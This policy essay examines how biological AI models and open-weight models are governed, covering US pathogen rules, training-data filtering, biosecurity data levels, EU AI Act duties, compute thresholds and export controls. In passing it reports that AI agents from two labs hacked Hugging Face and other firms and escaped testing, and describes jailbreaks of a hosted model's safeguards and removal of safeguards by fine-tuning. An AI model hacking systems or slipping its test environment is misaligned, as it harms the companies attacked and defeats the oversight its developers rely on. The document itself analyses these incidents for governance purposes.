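Laboratory review works best when the same people design and make an agent under the same grant. Once a university has published a model's weights, a privately funded company or a laboratory in another country could do the laboratory work where the policy doesn't apply, and nobody would have reviewed either the design or the laboratory work. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, explain that oversight of biology has relied on things officials can see, such as grant proposals, laboratory protocols, manuscripts and shipments. A dangerous capability in a weights file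 is much harder to see, and other research groups may have adopted the model before anybody examines it.

Biological models may also leave less laboratory work to review. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue that the purpose of these models is to replace slow, expensive experiments with computation. If the models succeed, a reviewer who looks only at experiments will see the project later, when most of the decisions have been made.

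Other American rules do little to fill the gap. The 2024 policy recommended oversight of computational models that could help someone design dangerous pathogens, but the 2026 policy replaced it. A 2023 executive order required developers to report any model they trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. Training Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, more than 20 times the threshold, but the incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released the model.

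Export controls remain in force, but they mostly cover unpublished information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) shows that they can even hinder safety testing. If an American tester shares certain results with a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law may treat this as an export to Canada. Getting a licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks.

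The 2026 policy addresses AI by directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including computational research. Nextgov describes the group as an oversight body that will review how scientists use the technology, but the policy gives it no power over any model, no deadline and no duty to publish its findings. The group could still influence the rules, because OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and consider risks from new technology. Four years is a long time in this field, given how many people downloaded Evo 2 in its first year.

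### Removing hazardous data before training

Brixi and colleagues left viruses out of Evo 2's training data, a decision about what the model should not learn that didn't require predicting who would use it or why. Data filtering is attractive as upstream governance, particularly for open weights, because it doesn't depend on such predictions, takes effect before release and doesn't require the developer to monitor anyone afterwards.

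The most thorough public test of the idea used language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text for comparison. For the others, they first flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version left out all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller set used in the last phase. A milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents that had been flagged in the last-phase set, so it removed only about 5% of that set. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

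O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so they dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version, where models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

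The filtering caused no noticeable loss of general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 school and professional subjects outside biology. These results don't show what a biologist would lose, though a vaccine researcher would probably notice the difference. The team left virology and medical genetics out of its general knowledge tests because those subjects overlapped too much with the material it wanted to remove. The strictest filter also discarded about one document in twelve, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the models in ways that standard tests don't measure.

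The clearest advantage of filtering was its durability. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and further training can undo these within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of deliberate training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the study. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text weakened those other safeguards, but it did not affect the filtered models' scores. This matters because most people who adapt a model do not want to make it dangerous and may not realise that they have removed a protection.

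Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. Another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They point out that a person with a search tool could find the same information without the model, so the added risk may be small.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, so a developer can remove it, but a model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive. Filtering would therefore do little about fraud or harassment.

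The study's models were also small and weaker than other models of their size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remained, and the experiments can't rule this out.

A filter needs a list of hazards, even if it doesn't need a list of uses. Biology has no agreed list like the catalogue of known abuse images that LAION could have used. O'Brien and colleagues included "pathogen" among their search terms, but the word appears throughout ordinary medicine.

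### Grading biological data by hazard

Leaving data out of a model's training set protects less if anyone can still download that data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the most hazardous data at the source. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it.

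| Level | Data it would cover | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Data on the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as the range of species they infect | Accredited users only |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
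| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

The controls would apply only to new data, so viral genomes already in public databases would stay there. At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a secure environment similar to UK Biobank's platform, with checks on anything they wanted to take out. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in that environment, because the scheme treats such a model as a hazard in itself.

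Bloomfield and colleagues designed the scheme to avoid several weaknesses of pathogen oversight. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind all scientists, including those without federal funding. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

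They also want rules clear enough that two committees would reach the same answer, and they criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated". Yet their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They leave the board to turn these definitions into specific lists of virus families, data types and quantities, which will be the hardest part of the work.

There is some evidence that the approach would reduce risk, since both ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on viruses when their developers left viral data out. But the levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous than its genetic sequence. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if this became common.

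Support for the idea is broad but not very specific. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, however, the researchers endorsed the general principle of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The levels were a later attempt to put that principle into practice.

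The most serious objection from open science is that access controls could slow research at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells, and companies used the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant this one would be, and a committee might not have met yet. An exception that took effect automatically when a new virus began to infect people would be faster, but it would also release the data when the security case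 for restricting them was strong.

Some scientists would prefer to wait for firmer evidence of danger. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) supports a recommendation by the US National Academies to tie responses to particular developments rather than impose blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. This approach suits hosted models, whose owners can add controls later, better than open data, which people will already have copied by the time the evidence arrives.

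Bloomfield and colleagues reply that narrow controls on data could help open science. If the data that would make a model dangerous were hard to get, developers could publish the model itself with less worry. The argument depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since a single open database abroad would make the controls useless. It also depends on funding, because small laboratories couldn't afford secure computers large enough to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform.

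### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Controls on data can't show what a finished model can do. Pannu and colleagues want developers to test biological models before release for specific capabilities, such as designing changes that would make a pathogen spread more easily. They based their list of capabilities on the experimental outcomes in the 2024 policy on pathogen research. They reject lists of pathogens, as the 2026 policy does. They would start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic and have developers decide in advance which results would be unacceptable and how to respond to them.

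Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the list's examples when it was published in May 2025. This supports testing models over a general ban, since most would presumably pass. But the tests are difficult to build. A DNA model can't answer a set of questions the way a language model can, so Evo 2's developers adapted an existing scientific benchmark. Finding out for certain whether a dangerous design works would require someone to make it, which the tests are supposed to prevent. Researchers are therefore looking for harmless tasks that require similar skill.

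Developers can still give some users access to a model that fails review. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with checks on who the users are, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI already does something similar through Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers and government partners access to its life science models. Benjamin Trump and colleagues suggest using the time before a wider release to strengthen defences, for instance by updating the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also suggest that testers consider what a model might do if somebody later gave it more data, because testing only the current model would miss this.

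Benjamin Trump and colleagues are wary of leaving these decisions to developers. A company could use a safety delay to protect its commercial position, or admit only large institutions it already knows. Diagnostic laboratories and scientists in the regions most exposed to outbreaks might then have to wait, even though they could do a great deal to reduce the risk. Trump and colleagues therefore want independent audits, public criteria for ending the delay, and a published account of what changed during it.

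Universities pose a different problem because the academic custom is to publish code and weights as soon as a paper is ready. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have signed a voluntary commitment to test for safety and security concerns before release. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed it, note that the commitment does not define which capabilities count as dangerous.

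## European duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act, a regulation the European Union published in July 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Many developers of biological models have only volunteered to do such testing. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how people would use them, and the finished Act keeps this structure. It bans some uses and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, which include sorting job applications and scoring borrowers, according to the Commission's *AI Act* overview.

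To classify a system this way, a regulator must know its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind. The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The online shop's credit model has an obvious purpose, but a large language model can score borrowers or translate recipes, and its developer may not have planned for either. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

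### Which models count

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indicator. A model normally counts if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for training a model with a billion weights on large amounts of data. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, The Stack reported.

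Whisper would probably fall outside the definition. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations to transcribe speech, which passes the threshold but doesn't count if transcription is all it does well. OpenAI might therefore have owed no duties for Whisper under this chapter, even though hospitals adopted it for a use OpenAI had advised against. Evo 2 is also well above the threshold, but it generates genetic sequences instead of language. The Commission allows exceptions for models that prove to be general without meeting the indicator, but it is unclear whether Evo 2 would qualify. The chapter was built around language and image models, and a narrower model can still have serious uses that its developer didn't intend.

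### What developers must document

Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to write technical documentation for the authorities and separate documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what those companies should receive:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable use policy
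- its design, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- instructions for integrating it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected them

A company that doesn't get this information can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Models already on the market on that date, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

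Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

| Duty | Most models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
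| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption rests on the idea that an open model is already transparent. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the design and information about usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations. People who build on the model should therefore learn much of what they need, although Chae and colleagues found that many model cards contain only general warnings. The copyright and summary duties remain because open weights don't reveal what is in the training data.

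The licence must also meet the European Commission's definition of free and open-source. It can't require large users to obtain a separate licence, so Llama 4, with its limit of 700 million monthly users, would probably not qualify. Kimi K3's revenue clause should disqualify it too. The Commission's guidelines are less clear about bans on harmful uses. One passage allows hardly any restrictions beyond credit to the developer and sharing on the same terms. Another would let a developer keep the exemption while placing proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

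### Systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market. This impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, if these can spread widely through products built on the model. The law presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a hundred times the guideline for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

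A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. It can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards. This limit is sensible, particularly for open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

Once a model is in this category, its provider must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run.

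"Reasonably foreseeable" resembles the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the American pathogen framework, which auditors criticised as subjective. A provider has to consider what people could do with its model's abilities, but it doesn't have to list every use. The words "reasonably foreseeable" alone don't settle how wide a range of uses the provider must consider. Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice.

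### From the law to the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and describes a process that starts before release.

1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess and manage risk, and who is responsible.
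2. It identifies the risks to examine. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.
3. It works out how each kind of harm could happen and tests whether the model could contribute.
4. It compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance, mainly in terms of capabilities, and leaves a margin for error.
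5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
6. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office when it puts the model on the market, then watches for incidents and updates the assessment.

This is the European version of a capability threshold. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, determines which developers must do this work, and the test results determine what they must do next. The Code also takes account of how a developer releases its model. Safeguards should withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can filter the training data or delay publishing the weights. A model's refusals should therefore count for little in a plan to release open weights if anyone can remove them by fine-tuning.

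Developers still set their own risk levels and judge their own results. The AI Office receives a report, but developers don't need its approval before releasing the model.

Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate, and the Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments. But only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land.

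### Computing power as a measure of danger

Developers have to reserve computing power before training begins, so they can estimate the total early. The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. Under a compute threshold, regulators can also tell which companies are covered without first agreeing on what counts as a dangerous capability. A rule based only on test results would require every developer to run expensive tests, including the many whose models are too weak to be a concern.

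Training compute is still a rough guide to ability. For most large language models, it is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. The guidelines include a model with only 600 million weights that was trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another model has 3.8 billion weights, about six times as many, but was trained with only 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so it falls below the threshold for a general-purpose model.

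The counting rules leave a more serious gap. A developer that distils a small model from a powerful one doesn't have to count the operations used to train the powerful model, so the small model could inherit a good deal of ability and remain far below 10<sup>25</sup>. Improvements after training cause a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe many that need hardly any more training but are worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute. On that measure, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations could come to perform like one above the threshold.

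The compute threshold also doesn't measure what a model has learned. Evo 2 was trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and a model trained specifically on dangerous viruses might be too. The Commission can change the threshold, add other criteria or designate individual models, but it can only designate models it knows about. The threshold seems a reasonable way to decide which large developers to examine, but it doesn't justify assuming that every model below it is safe.

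### One model, two companies and a third of the computing power

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer carries out the full assessment and publishes the weights.

A recruitment software company then fine-tunes the model on 2 billion tokens of job applications. This takes 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, one ten-thousandth of the original training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third would be 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to fine-tune on about 6.7 trillion tokens. The recruitment company therefore has no duties as a model provider.

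If a company sells a system that ranks job applicants using another developer's model, the company is the provider of a high-risk system, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. It has to manage the risks, document the system, keep records and make human oversight possible. The model's developer doesn't have these duties because it didn't choose the use.

Article 25 extends the same principle to finished products. If an employer takes a general chatbot and changes its intended purpose to ranking applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This gives providers a reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, as some already did in 2025.

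Article 25 deals well with unknown uses because the duty falls on whoever chooses the use, starting when they choose it. The compatible-use test works similarly, but Article 25 applies whether or not the model contains personal data. Its weakness is that an employer who repurposes a chatbot may not know about the duty, and the authorities may never find out about the new use.

The one-third guideline works less well for dangerous modifications. Suppose someone trains the example model to answer questions about biological weapons, using 300 million tokens, the same amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks. This takes 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about 1/22,000 of the guideline's threshold. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that very few modifications come close to the threshold. The European Commission acknowledges this and says the guideline is mainly intended for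 the future.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final text calls the guideline an "indicative criterion", whereas the draft had treated it as a rule. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle pursue somebody who made a small but dangerous change. The Commission justified the guideline partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will alter the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee at least some smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

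Modest changes could also take a model past the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations without giving either company the duties that apply above it. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and another company added 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the total would exceed the threshold. But the developer's own training would still be below it, and the second company would normally not become a provider because it used less than a third of the original amount.

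### Whether to regulate people who modify models

Williams and colleagues considered whether lawmakers should put duties directly on downstream developers, people who modify a model somebody else built. Direct rules would let a regulator act against someone who made a model more dangerous. They would also stop a company from avoiding its duties by having a subsidiary do the risky training.

However, there are a great many downstream developers. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Small firms might give up or ignore the rules, and a regulator would struggle to check them all. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm caused by a modification, although this may be because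 harm is hard to trace to a particular modification.

They recommend first requiring the original developers to consider how others might modify their models, and issuing voluntary guidance for everyone else. If harm continues, lawmakers could regulate a small group of downstream developers. This group would include only those who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think their change could create an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register and then show either that the modified model was no riskier than the original or that they had dealt with the extra risk.

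This test suits the example better than the one-third guideline. It would cover the person who trained the model on biological weapons and leave out the recruitment company, however much computing power each had used. It would be less effective against accidents, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without the developer noticing. An anonymous wrongdoer wouldn't register under this test either, but an authority that identified one would at least have a clear rule to enforce.

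Williams and colleagues also looked at how other industries deal with changes to a product after its maker has sold it.

- **Medicines:** A company that makes a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the original. Manufacturers can make minor changes to an approved medicine after notifying the regulator, but major ones need approval first.
- **Aircraft:** Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft, for instance by adding wingtips that save fuel, needs a supplemental certificate. The regulator examines how the change affects the whole aircraft.
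- **Chemicals:** EU suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used in explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, and report suspicious purchases.

The aircraft rule offers the most useful lesson, which is to judge a modification by its effect on safety rather than its size. A single new line of flight control software could bring down a plane. But aviation and medicines regulators approve the original product, so they can compare a change with it, and they deal with a limited number of companies. The AI Office doesn't approve models, and anyone with a rented computer can modify one. Checking buyers is practical for a company that hosts its model and lets customers fine-tune it, but a developer that has published the weights has no buyers to check.

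### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

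The first major case concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face and three other companies, and the AI Office began looking into the hacks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal proceedings that month.

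Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the difficulty is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats every stage from the main training run onwards as part of the same model's life, which would help the Commission if the agents ran on versions of models already on sale. If the companies' interpretation prevails, the Act will apply fully only after release, when developers of open-weight models lose control of them.

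The rules for high-risk systems are further behind. In 2026 the EU delayed them by amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed changes to the GDPR. According to European Parliament Research, the delay was partly due to missing technical standards, for which the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments bought time without fixing them.

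The amendments also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Developers' licences had prohibited these uses for years with little effect. The recruitment company, however, can sell its ranking software for another year before the high-risk duties apply.

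## Open weights in United States policy

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk has to test it whether or not it publishes the weights. American officials, by contrast, have considered restricting open weights several times since 2023 but have not yet done so. Both export controls they wrote for AI models applied to models whose developers had not published the weights.

### The 2024 report

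In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The study covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models that could seriously threaten security or public health.

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of NTIA's report, compares three policies. The government could restrict publication through bans, export controls or compulsory staged release. It could leave publication unrestricted but monitor models for unacceptable risks and prepare to respond. Or it could accept open weights and perhaps subsidise them.

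NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Restrictions might make it harder to design a biological weapon with a model trained on biological data. But they would also shut out researchers who study models' flaws, and they could drive developers to countries with looser rules. People were making sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, with models well below the size the study covered, so restrictions on large models would not have prevented this harm. The largest version of Stable Diffusion 3 had only 8 billion weights.

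Monitoring would draw on test results, information from developers and hosting platforms, and signs of harm in the wider economy. NTIA acknowledged that this would be expensive for the government. Officials who discover that a published model is dangerous can restrict only later models, so monitoring prevents harm reliably only if they see the test results before release.

### The export rule of January 2025

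Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued a rule on AI chips and models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a company to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved users. The law firm Faegre Drinker gives the cutoff as more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, ten times the European threshold for presuming systemic risk.

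The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not require a licence to export open weights, citing a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). It also placed no new limits on apps and APIs, so people abroad could still have used the controlled models without having the weights.

BIS controlled closed weights because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Publication has the same result, so the exemption for open weights looks odd as security policy. On the face of it, a company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre could have posted them online for everyone. The exemption makes more sense legally, because American export rules generally don't cover software that is already widely available. BIS also said it wanted to address only "the starkest risks" at the frontier, and open models were behind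 the best closed ones.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The withdrawal also removed the export category that the bureau had created for model weights, so the government had to improvise a year later.

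### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

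The concern turned out to be based on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order had a doubtful legal basis. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. It also treated the use of a hosted model as an export, although a person who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 opinion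 that a cloud company is not the exporter of technology its customers create and download using its computers.

The Commerce Department could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, so access is nearly as good as possession. In response, Harvard Law Review compares hosted models to compiled software, which people can reverse engineer with effort but which the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States expressly exclude. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

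On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quicker warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

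Hosting made it possible to withdraw Fable from hundreds of millions of people within hours and to repair its safeguards before it returned. Hosting also let the government shut down a product on weak evidence. A developer that wants to avoid such an order now has a reason to publish its weights, though officials presumably intended the opposite.

### Marginal risk as a test

Anthropic's defence of Fable relied on marginal risk, the extra danger a release creates. The company tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Many of them, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit in the report.

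In these cases, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the comparison doesn't show what else the bypass might have unlocked. But it is still the right sort of comparison, and officials should have made it before sending the letter.

For open weights, the test compares two situations. In one, a person with a given level of skill and money attempts something harmful using everything already available, including search engines, older open models, and hosted models whose safeguards might fail. In the other, the same person also has the new weights. Evaluators should assume that this person will fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, because that is cheap. If 2 attempts in 100 succeed with existing tools and 3 in 100 succeed when the new model is added, the marginal risk is one extra success per 100 attempts.

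The best evidence would come from controlled trials in which volunteers attempt a safe version of the task, some with the model and some without. A high score on a test of hazardous knowledge is weaker evidence, since knowing a fact is only part of carrying out an attack. Both kinds of evidence can be scarce. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools such as Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, could help someone design a biological weapon.

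Evaluators also have to consider how widely a new ability applies and how much skill it takes to use. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses of a model's safeguards on these two criteria and two others: how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, and how easily others could discover it. Most of these criteria also apply to open weights, although discovery is hardly an obstacle when methods for removing safeguards are public.

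The risk a release adds depends on which other models are already available. A release that adds a lot of risk in June may add almost none in December if somebody else has published an equally capable model. This makes added risk an unreliable test over a long series of releases. If five models in turn each add one success per 100 attempts, the total rises from 2 to 7, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Regulators could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

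The marginal risk of an open model also depends on the safeguards on closed models. An open model that could help with an attack adds considerable risk if a hosted model with the same ability reliably refuses, but little if anyone can get the hosted model to help. Better safeguards at companies like Anthropic therefore increase the marginal risk of releasing the weights of a comparable model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

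Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the gap between open and closed models using general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. At the start of December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity.

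The cybersecurity estimate is more useful for judging marginal risk, because a model can have a high average score and still be weak at the skill an attacker needs. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so open models are more than three months behind the strongest closed ones.

A gap like this gives defenders some time. If Epoch AI's estimate held for Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability in December 2026 or January 2027. The organisations that received Mythos 5 in June would have had about half a year to find and fix flaws in their own software. That is long enough to patch a web browser but probably not to replace old equipment in a power station.

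### The dispute over Kimi K3 and the August exemption

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the shrinking gap a political issue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes K3 as approaching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as Lawfare reported.

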